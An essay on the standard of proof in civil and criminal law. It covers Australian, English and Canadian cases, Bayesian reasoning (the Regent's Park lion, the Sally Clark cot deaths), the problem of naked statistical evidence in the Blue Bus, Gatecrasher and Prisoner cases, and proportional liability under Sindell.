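In *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), a husband in Victoria sought a divorce, alleging that his wife had committed adultery while they were living apart. *Perfectly Safe, Five Times out of Six* (Stratton, 2019) describes how weak his case was. His witnesses said that the wife and her alleged lover had admitted the affair, but both denied it, and a man present at one of the conversations had heard no admission. The trial judge could not fault the manner of any witness and said he did not know what to believe. In an ordinary civil case he might have thought the probabilities favoured the husband, but he refused the divorce because he was not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt.

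The High Court of Australia dismissed the husband's appeal by four votes to one. In the judgment that lawyers still quote, Justice Dixon held that a civil court must be reasonably satisfied of an allegation, and that what it takes to satisfy the court depends on how serious the allegation is, how unlikely it is and how grave the consequences of a finding would be. He said that "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences" should not be enough to establish a serious allegation. He denied that he was creating a third standard between the civil and criminal ones.

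Some of his colleagues disagreed. Chief Justice Latham, who dissented, wanted courts to apply the ordinary standard with particular care, while Justices Starke and McTiernan wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt. Dixon upheld the decision of a trial judge who had conceded that the husband's case was perhaps the more probable. Stratton reconciles this with an ordinary civil standard by noting that Australian law also requires the judge to actually believe the allegation, not merely think it more likely than not. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because a judge who finds an allegation probable but must also believe it is in practice requiring more than a bare probability.

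In 1949 the High Court seemed to adopt the higher standard in a case where a mother claimed that a hospital had swapped her baby with another family's. Three judges required her to exclude all reasonable doubt. The court settled on the ordinary standard in *Neat Holdings v Karajan Holdings* (1992), where two companies accused each other of fraud. The majority held that even fraud need only be proved on the balance of probabilities, but that courts should not find it lightly because people do not ordinarily commit it.

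*Briginshaw* is one of the most cited decisions in Australian law, and it matters most when a civil court must decide whether someone committed a crime. In *Roberts-Smith v Fairfax Media Publications* (2025), a decorated soldier had sued newspapers for defamation, and an appeal court upheld a finding that the newspapers had proved, to the civil standard, that he took part in murdering unarmed Afghans.

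### How Britain and Canada settled the question

The English confusion came largely from *Re H* (1996). A fifteen-year-old girl said her mother's partner had sexually abused her, and the local authority wanted to take her three younger sisters into care. The trial judge suspected she was telling the truth but did not find the abuse proved. In the House of Lords, Lord Nicholls said the standard was the balance of probabilities, but that serious events are generally less likely and so need stronger evidence. Judges and barristers shortened this to the slogan that the more serious the allegation, the more cogent the evidence needed to prove it. According to the blog post *Lioness or Alsatian?* (2008), even a later Law Lord seems to have read Nicholls as raising the standard itself.

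The House of Lords returned to the subject in *In re B (Children)* (2008), where a High Court judge could not decide whether a man had abused his stepdaughter, and the future of two younger children depended on the answer. Lord Hoffmann explained how earlier decisions had caused confusion about the standard of proof. Some judges had called a proceeding civil but applied something like the criminal standard because so much was at stake. Others had only said that improbable events take strong evidence to prove, and some had confused the two ideas. In an immigration case, Lord Scarman had called the choice between the standards "largely a matter of words".

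Lady Hale held, and the other judges agreed, that the standard for these facts was the simple balance of probabilities, however serious the allegation or its consequences. She saw "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability". Murder is rare, but it is not an improbable explanation for a body with its throat cut and no weapon nearby. Drug abuse by parents can seriously harm a child and is all too common. Stratton makes the same point with domestic violence, which is serious and common, and with the old New South Wales offence of obstructing a clergyman in his duties, which is minor and seems hardly ever to happen.

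Lady Hale also observed that an act can stop being improbable once other evidence shows that somebody did it. Suppose only two people looked after a baby, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of violently injuring a child. If doctors then establish that one of the two must have broken the baby's bones, the probability for each rises to one half, assuming nothing else distinguishes them. The court would be wrong to require especially strong evidence against either carer just because such violence is generally unlikely.

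She thought the consequences were serious either way, because a wrong finding of abuse may break up a family and a failure to find real abuse may leave a child with an abuser. Kaplow makes a similar objection to judges who justify the criminal standard by what the accused may lose.

A few months later, the Supreme Court of Canada took the same approach in *F.H. v. McDougall* (2008). *Only One Civil Standard of Proof* (2008) explains that F.H. attended the Sechelt Indian Residential School in British Columbia in the 1960s and sued in 2000 over physical and sexual assaults there. The trial judge believed him despite inconsistencies in his evidence. A majority of the appeal court reversed her finding of sexual assault because she had not tested those inconsistencies against a standard "commensurate with the allegation". The Supreme Court unanimously restored her decision. The Court had apparently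 already rejected a shifting standard in 1982, but the Military Police Complaints Commission's *Let's Be Clear About Clear and Convincing Postscript* says that not everyone noticed.

Justice Rothstein argued that judges can understand "more likely than not" but not a threshold of 60 or 70 per cent. He also found it odd for a judge to conclude that an event probably happened and then, because some higher standard was not met, that it did not. That argument is too broad, because it would also apply whenever a criminal court acquits someone who is probably guilty, and American courts have long applied the standard of clear and convincing evidence. His objection to requiring special scrutiny of the evidence in grave cases is stronger, because such a rule would imply that judges may be careless in other cases.

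Not every common-law court agreed with the Canadian ruling in *McDougall*. *Our ethos is different from yours* (2008) contrasts it with a New Zealand Supreme Court decision from the same year, in which the majority kept a flexible civil standard for a dentist's disciplinary case. British courts had also found a way to protect people in some civil proceedings without an intermediate standard. Simester's *Standard of Proof in Civil Litigation* (2008), a response to *McDougall*, points to a 2002 case on anti-social behaviour orders, in which the House of Lords treated the proceedings as civil but required proof akin to the criminal standard. Lord Brown later thought it would have been more logical to say openly that the criminal standard applied.

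### The animal in Regent's Park

British judges illustrate inherent improbability with the example of an animal seen in Regent's Park, the London park that contains the zoo. In 2001 Lord Hoffmann remarked that it would take more cogent evidence to show that the animal was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian. Lady Hale added in *In re B* that it depends where in the park someone saw it. The animal is more likely to be a dog if it was on grass where people walk their dogs, but it may well be a lion if it was next to the lions' enclosure and the door was open.

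Suppose a witness reports a lion, and that this report is 1,000 times as probable if the animal was a lion as if it was a dog. On the grass, the prior odds of a lion might be 1 to 10,000. Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, gives

**1/10,000 × 1,000 = 1/10**

The odds are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent, so the witness probably saw a dog. Beside the open enclosure, the prior odds might be 1 to 2:

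**1/2 × 1,000 = 500**

Now the odds are 500 to 1 in favour of a lion, a probability of 99.8 per cent. The witness is equally reliable in both places, and the standard of proof is the same. A lion would also be equally dangerous in both, so the seriousness of the claim does not explain the difference.

The example tests the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which Stratton traces to the sociologist Marcello Truzzi and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The evidence needs a likelihood ratio above 10,000 to make a lion more likely than not on the grass, but only above 2 beside the enclosure. The maxim is therefore correct only if "extraordinary" means improbable in the circumstances, not shocking or rare in the world at large.

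Nor does the evidence have to be of an unusual kind. If a second person on the grass independently reports a lion, with the same likelihood ratio, the odds rise from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1. Two ordinary witnesses have proved a very unlikely claim. (If both of them glimpsed the same large tawny dog at dusk, their reports are not independent and the second adds little.)

A single routine report can be enough to justify believing that something very unlikely happened. Readers are right to believe a newspaper's report of the winning lottery numbers, even though the prior probability of that combination may have been 1 in 14 million. If the paper makes a mistake one time in a thousand, and a mistake is equally likely to produce any other combination, it would very rarely print this particular one by accident. That small chance cancels out the low prior probability, so the odds that the report is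 correct are 999 to 1. A stranger who says he holds the winning ticket deserves less trust, because people who lie about the lottery usually claim to have won. In the same way, an accuser's word about a rare act may be strong evidence if people seldom make that accusation falsely, but weak evidence if they have a particular reason to do so.

### Sally Clark and the prosecutor's fallacy

Evidence can also fit an explanation very well and still leave it improbable. Stratton imagines a householder who hears noises in the attic. The noises would be almost certain if religious rats were holding a festival there, and only fairly likely if the rats were ordinary. On his figures, ordinary rats are still about 6,000 times more probable, because they were so much more probable before the householder heard anything.

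An English court faced this kind of comparison in the far more serious case of Sally Clark, a solicitor who lost one baby son in December 1996 and another in January 1998. The prosecution said she had killed both, and a jury convicted her of murder in 1999. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had told the jurors that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden infant deaths with no explanation) in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National four years in a row.

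The number came from a study that put the risk of one cot death at 1 in 8,543 for a family with no smokers, at least one wage earner and a mother over 26. Meadow squared it:

**1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000**

Squaring is correct only if the two deaths are independent, meaning that the first does not change the risk of the second. But brothers share genes and a home, and an unknown cause that killed one could also kill the other. If a family that has lost one baby faced, say, a 1 in 100 risk of losing the next, the combined figure would be about 1 in 850,000, more than eighty times as high as Meadow's.

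Even with a correct figure, the jury could still have fallen for the prosecutor's fallacy by reading the chance of two cot deaths as the chance that Clark was innocent. Two cot deaths in one family are very rare, but so are mothers who murder two babies. Since both boys had died, the jury needed to know which of these rare explanations was more probable. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that double cot deaths outnumber double infant murders by about nine to one. Such estimates are rough, partly because an undetected murder may be mistaken for a cot death. If Hill's is about right, the odds before any evidence specific to the family were 9 to 1 in Clark's favour. For the odds of guilt to reach 10 to 1, the medical evidence would have had to be 90 times as probable if she had killed the boys as if they had died naturally.

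The Court of Appeal dismissed her first appeal in 2000 because it thought the rest of the evidence overwhelming. It quashed both convictions in January 2003 because a prosecution pathologist had failed to disclose laboratory tests that found bacteria in samples from the second boy's body, including the fluid around his brain and spine. The jury had therefore never considered whether an infection killed him. Because the prosecution had relied on the two deaths together, neither conviction was safe. The judges added that, if counsel had fully argued the statistical point, it would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal.

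The undisclosed tests also show a limit of the calculation with Hill's figures. It compares only murder and unexplained death, so it leaves out death from infection, and omitting a possible explanation can distort the answer as badly as using a wrong number.

### What to assume before hearing the evidence

Calculations like these need a prior probability, and in a criminal trial the law presumes that the accused is innocent. Lawyers usually treat this presumption as a rule about who must prove what and a warning not to hold the arrest or the charge against the defendant. There are several ways to express it as a number. The table shows what each would imply if the prosecution then produced evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

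| Starting assumption | Prior odds of guilt | Odds after the evidence | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accused is certainly innocent | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Any of 100,000 local adults is equally likely to be the culprit | 1 to 99,999 | about 1 to 100 | 1% |
| The accused is as likely to be guilty as innocent | 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| The accused is a typical defendant, and 90 per cent of defendants are guilty | 9 to 1 | 9,000 to 1 | 99.99% |

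If jurors took the presumption of innocence literally and started with a prior probability of guilt of zero, no evidence could ever lead them to convict. Starting at even odds disadvantages the accused, although it may sound neutral. If the culprit's blood type is one that a tenth of the population shares, a match would raise even odds to 10 to 1 in favor of guilt, and a jury that requires a probability of 0.9 could convict on the blood evidence alone.

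Starting from the proportion of defendants who are guilty is worse. Prosecutors bring charges because of the evidence they have, so a jury that starts from this figure and then hears the same evidence counts it twice. The jury would also begin the trial 90 per cent sure of guilt, which is nearly enough to convict.

Treating the accused as one of the people who could have committed the crime fits the presumption of innocence best, because it makes the accused no more suspect than anyone else in that group. This works well when the only question is who did it. But somebody has to decide how large the group is, and the method doesn't help when the dispute is about consent or about whether a death was a crime. Probably no single number expresses the presumption in every case.

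Courts do rely on some general frequencies. The court in *Neat Holdings* reasoned that people do not ordinarily commit fraud, which is a loose appeal to a base rate (how common something is in a group). Choosing the right group is difficult. By the time a fraud case reaches trial, the defendant has often made a statement that everyone agrees was false, so the share of such false statements that are deliberate matters more than the share of citizens who are fraudsters. If one in five of those statements is deliberate, the prior odds of fraud are 1 to 4, and evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4 makes fraud more likely than not. Stratton criticises Australian courts for simply assuming that serious allegations are unlikely.

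Base rates for groups of people raise further objections. Suppose men of a certain age and neighbourhood commit more burglaries than other people. A court that started with higher odds against one of them would be counting other people's crimes against him, and he could do nothing to change that. He also belongs to many other groups, such as fathers, nurses and people without a criminal record, each with a different rate. If the rates come from past convictions, they repeat any bias in whom the police chose to investigate. There is a good case for using frequencies to compare explanations of an event, as in Clark's trial, but a much weaker one for using them to treat a person as more suspect because of who he is.

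### Fixed and flexible standards

*In re B* and *McDougall* show that a court can allow for improbability without changing the standard of proof, but this doesn't settle whether the standard should vary. Kaplan's rule implies that it should change whenever the relative harm of the two possible errors changes. Ross asks whether criminal courts should use different standards for different crimes. For centuries, English law required two eyewitnesses to convict someone of treason, and the American Constitution still requires two witnesses.

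Ross finds the usual arguments for a uniform standard of proof weak. Equal treatment does not require identical treatment, since some countries give juries only to people accused of serious crimes and nobody thinks this denies other defendants the protection of the law. People readily accept civil judgments, which require less proof, so they might also keep their confidence in convictions that required less. He also doubts that Blackstone's ratio can apply to every crime. It may be better to let ten murderers go than to execute one innocent person, but letting them go is hardly better than fining one innocent person £100 for stealing a chocolate bar.

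That last comparison is unfair to Blackstone, whose maxim compares errors within a class of cases. A defender of the single standard could reasonably argue that it is better to let ten chocolate thieves go than to fine one innocent shopper.

Ross thinks a standard based on all the consequences would have perverse results. If murderers reoffended often and long sentences deterred other people from killing, the benefits of convicting the guilty could justify a lower standard for murder than for petty theft. He proposes instead that a harsher punishment should raise the standard, but the danger of releasing a guilty person should never lower it. For example, he thinks judges in a country that cuts off a thief's hand should want stronger proof than judges in a country that only fines him.

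He bases this on a theory of belief. Someone walking past a spotted mushroom can reasonably believe it is safe on evidence that would not be enough for someone about to eat it. By convicting, a court invites the community to blame and punish the accused, so the belief behind the conviction needs better support when the punishment is severe. An acquittal, on his account, means only that the evidence was too weak, and the court is not vouching for how the person will behave in future.

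Philosophers who think that only evidence can make a belief reasonable reject the first step of Ross's argument. The legal scholar Federico Picinali similarly argues against a "floating" standard of reasonable doubt, on the grounds that the consequences of being wrong do not affect whether a doubt is reasonable. People who accept Ross's theory of belief may still question why it should count only one kind of error. A starving walker, for example, has reason to eat a mushroom on weaker evidence that it is safe than a well-fed walker would need. Laudan could similarly argue that the risk of releasing a violent offender should count, since the next victim suffers regardless of what the acquittal was meant to communicate. Ross avoids a lower standard for murder largely because he excludes the considerations that would produce it.

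In civil law, Stratton wants the threshold to depend on how bad each kind of error would be. In Russian roulette, which the title of his article refers to, a player with one bullet in six chambers can reasonably believe that the next chamber is empty, but should not pull the trigger for $100. If death is as bad as losing a million dollars, the player would need to be more than 99.99 per cent sure that the chamber is empty. Stratton applies this to courts that decide whether to deport asylum seekers, where the balance of probabilities would require a court to disregard a 40 per cent chance that someone faces persecution.

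The law can protect people from a risk without lowering the standard for past facts. Under *Re H*, a child is "likely" to suffer harm if there is a real possibility of it, even one well below 50 per cent, as long as the facts behind the prediction are proved. Under *In re B*, an unproved suspicion of past abuse cannot support such a prediction, however worrying it is. Lord Hoffmann acknowledged that this rule was a choice and not a matter of logic, and that for other predictions, such as air raid warnings, it might be prudent to act on unproved facts.

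Juries may vary the standard of proof even when no written rule tells them to. Ross suggests that "beyond reasonable doubt" may be vague enough for juries to adjust it to each case. He mentions that conviction rates rose in England when courts stopped sentencing people to transportation and death, but juries may earlier have acquitted people they were sure were guilty, to spare them the punishment. Surveys and experiments with jurors do not settle whether juries adjust the standard. If they do, they do it in private, and a defendant has no way of finding out that the jury accepted weaker proof.

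## When a high probability is not accepted as proof

The calculations about lions, blood types and cot deaths all assume legal probabilism, the view that evidence proves a claim once it raises the claim's probability above the threshold. Critics of this view point to cases where the evidence makes a claim very probable but most people still refuse to treat it as proved. In the best-known examples, the only evidence against a member of a group is a statistic about that group, which is called naked statistical evidence.

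### Buses, gatecrashers and prisoners

Laurence Tribe, the law professor who warned against trial by mathematics, made the first example famous in 1971. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind, and nobody else sees the accident. The Blue Bus company owns 80 per cent of the buses in town and the Red Bus company owns the rest. The probability that a Blue Bus vehicle hit her is therefore 80 per cent, but few people think she should win just by proving the company's share of the buses. (In Tribe's own wording, which Guerra-Pujol (2015), in *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof*, reproduces, the bus is known to be blue, and the defendant runs four-fifths of the town's blue buses.)

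The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the Gatecrasher case in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, and 501 of them have not paid. The organisers issued no tickets and no witness can say who paid, so the probability that any particular spectator is a gatecrasher is 50.1 per cent. If that satisfied the balance of probabilities, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

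The criminal example comes from the law professor Charles Nesson. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill the only guard. One prisoner takes no part, but no evidence shows which one. The state puts one of the hundred on trial, and the probability that he is guilty is 99 per cent. (Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* reports that Nesson's own version had a 4 per cent risk of error.) Raising the threshold would not remove the problem, because the example can always include more prisoners. With 10,000 prisoners, one of them innocent, the probability of guilt would be 99.99 per cent.

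### The bus in Winthrop

Tribe based his example on *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), a case decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court. Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop at about one o'clock on a February morning in 1941 when a bus came towards her at about forty miles an hour and forced her into a parked car. She described the bus as a "great big, long, wide affair" but could not say whose it was. Rapid Transit had the only franchise to run a bus line on Main Street, and its timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12.45 for a thirty-minute trip along that street. That bus should have been halfway through its trip at one o'clock, and it would have been coming towards Smith, who was driving towards Winthrop Highlands.

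The trial judge ordered a verdict for the company without letting the jury decide, and the higher court agreed. It pointed out that private or chartered buses could also use Main Street. The court said that perhaps "the mathematical chances somewhat favor" Smith's claim, but that this "was not enough." A preponderance of the evidence requires the judge or jury to actually believe the claim. According to an earlier decision the court quoted, nobody could find that an undescribed new car was coloured rather than black merely because most new cars were coloured.

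The comparison with car colours makes Smith's evidence look weaker than it was. The franchise, the timetable and the direction of travel all pointed to one company, and chartered buses cannot have been common on Main Street at one in the morning. The court never estimated how probable her claim was, so the decision is weak support for a rule that 80 or 99 per cent is not enough. The court also did not explain why a reasonable person couldn't believe the claim on this evidence. Guerra-Pujol adds that a witness who identified the bus as the company's could have been mistaken, so the bus could still have belonged to someone else.

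### How jurors react

The psychologist Gary Wells tested the reaction experimentally in 1992. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) summarises his finding that jurors are much more reluctant to find against a defendant when there is an 80 per cent chance that the defendant did something than when there is evidence, 80 per cent reliable, that the defendant did it. They rate the probability about the same in both cases. Later experiments have reproduced this "Wells effect".

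The finding complicates the research on jurors' thresholds, because Teitcher's method is based on the assumption that a person's verdict depends only on the probability they report. If Wells is right, the same person may convict at 75 per cent when the evidence is a witness's word but acquit at 80 per cent when it is a statistic. Wells's experiments cannot show which of these decisions is the mistake.

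### Convictions on a DNA match alone

Courts face a real version of the problem in "cold hit" cases, where the police match a DNA profile from a crime scene to someone in a database but have no other evidence against that person. The expert at trial can say only how rare the profile is. In *Missouri v. Abdelmalik* (2008), an American appeal court held that such a match can be enough to convict. Its conditions, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are that the amount, type and location of the DNA must not fit casual contact, and that the likelihood that it came from someone else must be one in a quintillion (a billion billion).

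How strongly a DNA match points to the suspect depends on how rare the profile is. Suppose that one unrelated person in ten million would match, and that any of 20 million people could have left the sample. About two people besides the culprit would match by coincidence, so without other evidence the probability that the suspect is the source is only about one in three. Ross describes experts as testifying that the probability of the DNA not being the suspect's is one in ten million, but that is the prosecutor's fallacy. If the chance of an unrelated person matching is one in a quintillion, a coincidental match is almost impossible, and a laboratory mix-up is more likely.

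Philosophers disagree about whether cold hits belong with the three imaginary cases. A theory that explains why the prisoner should go free may also imply that courts should release people who are almost certainly rapists or murderers.

### Missing evidence and missing causes

One explanation is that the probability in these cases is lower than it seems. The legal scholar David Kaye argued in 1979 that a court should be suspicious of a claimant who brings only a statistic. Mrs Brown could have asked for the companies' routes, repair records and drivers' rosters. If she did not, perhaps those documents would have hurt her case. The share of buses may also be the wrong figure. If each Red Bus vehicle has five times as many accidents as each Blue Bus vehicle, the odds that a Blue Bus vehicle hit her are 80 to 100, a probability of 44 per cent.

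Kaye's argument works well for Blue Bus but not for Prisoner, where nobody could have found anything more. *Smith* also fits it only partly, since the timetable was the sort of further evidence a claimant should look for. *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017) separates the question of how a real court would handle a gatecrasher from an "abstract gatecrasher", which excludes all such practical doubts by assumption. The puzzle remains in the abstract version. (Whether a court should refuse to decide on incomplete evidence is a separate question about evidential weight.)

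The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that the evidence must have a suitable causal connection with what the defendant did. A blue bus driving past a witness causes her to say that the bus was blue, but the Blue Bus company's share of the town's buses would have been the same whoever hit Mrs Brown. Likewise, the numbers at the rodeo and in the prison yard do not depend on whether this particular person paid or attacked. DNA is on a victim because someone left it there, so Thomson's test can allow a conviction on a cold hit.

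Ross presents a longer bus case as a difficulty for theories of this general kind. Blue runs 75 per cent of the buses on the route. The bus left tyre marks of a brand that 90 per cent of Blue's buses and 5 per cent of Red's use. It also lost a hubcap of a type found on 96 per cent of Blue's buses and 2 per cent of Red's. If the tyres and hubcaps are independent, the odds against Blue are

**75/25 × 90/5 × 96/2 = 3 × 18 × 48 = 2,592**

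Ross finds it much less plausible here that the company should escape liability, although all the evidence is still statistical. Thomson could agree with him, because the bus itself left the marks and the hubcap. It is harder for her to explain why a causal connection should matter to a court that wants the right answer. Two pieces of evidence that each make guilt 99 per cent probable will lead to mistakes equally often, whatever produced the evidence.

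Some probabilists make a similar point with likelihood ratios. The organisers could present the attendance figures against a spectator whether or not he had paid, so the figures have a likelihood ratio of 1 and no value as evidence. But Bayes' rule multiplies that ratio by the prior odds. In the bus case, if the court takes its prior odds from the companies' shares, it starts at 4 to 1 that the bus was Blue's, and multiplying by 1 leaves the odds there. The argument therefore works only if courts may not use group frequencies as a starting point. The philosopher Christian Dahlman also disputes that the ratio is 1, arguing that on plausible assumptions it is well above that.

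### Sensitivity and incentives

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explained the cases in 2012 with an idea from the theory of knowledge. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it if it had been false. Someone who sees a cup on a table in good light has a sensitive belief that the cup is there, because they would not have believed it if the cup had been missing. Someone who believes that a lottery ticket has lost, only because winning is so unlikely, would have believed it even if the ticket had won. A court that relies on the attendance figures is in the same position, since it would have found against the spectator even if he had paid.

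Ross objects that sensitivity is too demanding. Suppose several honest witnesses make the same mistake after a careful investigation, and the jury convicts an innocent man. The jury believed he was guilty even though he was not, so its belief was not sensitive, but the jury did nothing wrong. Defenders can reply that a court should use methods that usually produce sensitive beliefs, though they then have to say how to define a method and how often it must succeed.

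Enoch, Spectre and Fisher think courts should value sensitivity for its effect on incentives rather than for its own sake, and they accuse some of their colleagues of an "epistemic fetish". As in Demougin and Fluet's model, the law gives people a reason to obey a rule only if breaking it makes liability more likely. If the organisers can win against anyone in the seats, a spectator is liable whether or not he pays, so the threat of a lawsuit gives him no reason to pay. In the prison yard, a prisoner who expects to be convicted whatever he does has less reason to stand aside.

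This explains well why courts should reject the figures in Gatecrasher, but in Blue Bus the same reasoning favours accepting them. Suppose victims can never identify the bus. If courts reject the companies' shares as evidence, neither company pays, so neither has a legal reason to drive carefully. If courts accept them, Blue pays for every accident, including Red's, and it saves money each time one of its own drivers avoids a collision. Red still has no incentive, and the judge Richard Posner worried that companies would be penalised for being large, but some deterrence is better than none. Ross also doubts that such cases are common enough to influence how anyone behaves.

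### Normal errors, relevant doubts and knowledge

The philosopher Martin Smith thinks the important question is whether a mistake would need explaining. If a witness says she saw the accused take the money and he turns out to be innocent, people will ask what went wrong, such as whether she lied or the light was bad. If Mrs Brown wins and the bus turns out to have been red, nothing needs explaining, because a fifth of the buses were red. This test avoids the problem with sensitivity, because if the evidence in Ross's example had misled the jury, that would have needed explaining.

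However, whether an error calls for explanation may depend on how much a person knows. A psychologist who has studied thousands of identifications may be no more surprised by a mistaken witness than by a red bus. Smith also treats cold hits like the three imaginary cases, because a coincidental match needs no further explanation. He would therefore reject some of the strongest evidence courts hear while accepting witnesses who are wrong far more often. The longer bus case is also a problem for his view, because Red may well own a bus with the rare tyres and the rare hubcap. If that bus caused the accident, it would be improbable but would not call for explanation.

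Georgi Gardiner, who criticised Laudan's low thresholds, argues that proof requires ruling out every relevant way of being wrong, and that a relevant possibility need not be probable. In Prisoner, the possibility that the defendant was the man who stood aside is clearly relevant, and nothing rules it out. It is difficult to say what makes a possibility relevant without appealing to the verdict one already favours. Mistaken identification is a known cause of wrongful convictions, so it is unclear why a court may set that possibility aside in an eyewitness case but must take seriously the possibility that the defendant was the one innocent prisoner.

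Sarah Moss combines a similar idea with the theory that a court needs knowledge. To convict, a jury must know that the defendant is guilty, so it must be able to rule out every reasonable doubt. In a civil case, it need only believe that the defendant is at least 50 per cent likely to be liable, provided that this belief counts as knowledge. This explains the acquittal in Prisoner, because few people would say they know that a lottery ticket has lost. But nobody can know something false, so on her account a jury that convicts an innocent person has not met the standard, however good the evidence was. Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, finds this hard to accept, because it can be entirely reasonable to convict on misleading evidence.

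### Stable belief

Günther thinks rational belief is the right requirement for a verdict. He takes his definition from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. Roughly, it is rational to believe a claim if its probability is high and would stay above one half whatever else we learned, as long as the new information was compatible with the claim.

In Prisoner, the court starts with a 99 per cent probability that Prisoner 1 is guilty. Suppose it learned that the innocent man was either Prisoner 1 or Prisoner 2. This is compatible with Prisoner 1's guilt, because Prisoner 2 may be the innocent one. Each of them had a 1 in 100 chance of being innocent, so the probability that Prisoner 1 is guilty becomes

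**(1/100) / (2/100) = 1/2**

The probability of his guilt is no longer above one half, so the court should not believe he is guilty. Now suppose that a witness says she saw Prisoner 1 attack the guard, and that her evidence also makes his guilt 99 per cent probable. Günther says the court now has only two possibilities to consider, that she is right or that she is wrong. Nothing compatible with her being right could lower the probability, so the court may believe her and convict.

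The answer therefore depends on how the court divides up the possibilities. The philosopher Julia Staffel showed that even an irrelevant detail can change it. Suppose that exactly one of four people gatecrashed a football match, with probabilities of 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent. The belief that the first person did it is stable. But if the court also considers whether someone's unrelated coin toss landed heads or tails, each possibility splits in half. If the court then learns only that "the first person did it and the coin landed heads" is false, 70 percentage points of probability remain, including 30 for the first person. The probability that he did it is now 3/7, so the belief is no longer stable.

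Günther replies that a sensible court ignores irrelevant possibilities and uses the simplest division that leaves out nothing relevant. This answers the coin example, but the same problem arises in Blue Bus. If the court asks which company's bus hit Mrs Brown, there are two possibilities, and the 80 per cent belief in Blue's liability is stable. If it asks which of the town's 100 buses hit her, learning that it was either one particular blue bus or one particular red one would reduce the probability of Blue's liability to one half. Both questions are reasonable. Günther's preference for simplicity seems to favour the first, which would let Mrs Brown win.

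### Whether the reluctance is a bias

None of these theories rejects all three imaginary cases, accepts strong DNA evidence and explains why the difference matters. A simpler response is that people are wrong to distrust statistics. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistical evidence alone should be enough for a civil judgment or even a criminal conviction. Shaviro suggests that the prisoner's case may differ from an eyewitness case only in how visible the risk of error is. A conviction based on a witness's word also carries a risk, perhaps a larger one, but no one has stated it as a percentage.

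This argument is strongest in civil cases. Suppose that 100 people have accidents like Mrs Brown's and all sue the Blue Bus company. If courts accept the statistic, they will wrongly find against the company 20 times. If they refuse it, they will wrongly reject the claims of 80 people whom the company's buses injured. The balance of probabilities is supposed to treat these errors as equally bad, and refusing the statistic produces four times as many of them.

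Some people reject naked statistics because using them would make a mistake certain. If a court convicted all 100 prisoners, it would know that one was innocent. But a court that convicts 100 people in unrelated trials, each with a 99 per cent probability of guilt, should also expect to convict one innocent person. Knowing that one of the prisoners is innocent makes the error more vivid, but each prisoner is no more likely to be innocent than a defendant in one of those trials.

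Others say that judging people by their group fails to treat them as individuals who could have acted differently from their peers. This is a serious objection to convicting a prisoner because of what the other prisoners did, but a much weaker one for a bus company, which is not a person and has no character to insult. Ross imagines a town where one company runs all but 1 in 10,000 of the buses. A bus injures a pedestrian, who can no longer work, and nobody saw whose bus it was. Ross would not hesitate to make the company pay.

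Ross is more cautious about criminal trials. Enoch, Fisher and Spectre ask how many more assaults and murders a critic of statistical evidence would accept so that verdicts can have some philosophically attractive property. Ross answers that a conviction invites people to blame the offender, so it should rest on evidence that leads them to believe he is guilty. Bare statistics tend to produce only an estimate, though an extremely rare DNA profile may produce belief. This makes the rule depend partly on how the public reacts to numbers, and the two sides disagree about whether that reaction is rational. Ross concludes that no single answer will cover every case, which seems right. The incentives and the danger to innocent people both count against convicting the prisoner, but they are much weaker reasons to deny compensation to the injured person in Blue Bus.

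### Paying in proportion to the probability

A civil court can also divide the damages. The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriages. Judith Sindell's mother took it while pregnant, and Sindell said the drug had given her a bladder tumour and a condition that could lead to cancer. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula. After so many years, she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken, and the trial court dismissed her claim.

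California already had a rule for a simpler problem. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye. He could not tell whose shot it was, so the court required each hunter to prove that it was not his own. The court could not apply that rule unchanged to Sindell's case, because only five manufacturers were before it in the appeal and the responsible one might not be among them. By four votes to three, it adapted the rule. If Sindell sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken, each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it had not made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

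If the damages were $1 million, a company with 20 per cent of the market would pay $200,000. It would pay too much to women who had taken other companies' pills and too little to those who had taken its own, but over many cases it would pay for roughly the harm it had caused. Under the ordinary rule, a company with more than half the market would pay all the damages in every case, and if no company had that share, none would pay anything.

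Dividing the damages does not reduce the error in a single case. Suppose that Mrs Brown's injuries cost $100. If Blue pays everything, there is a 20 per cent chance that the wrong company has paid $100, an expected error of $20. If Blue pays $80 and Red pays $20, the wrong company always pays something. The expected error is

**0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $80 = $32**

Proportional liability is therefore less accurate in individual cases, but each company pays about the right total in the long run. The argument for it is strongest when the same companies cause many similar injuries.

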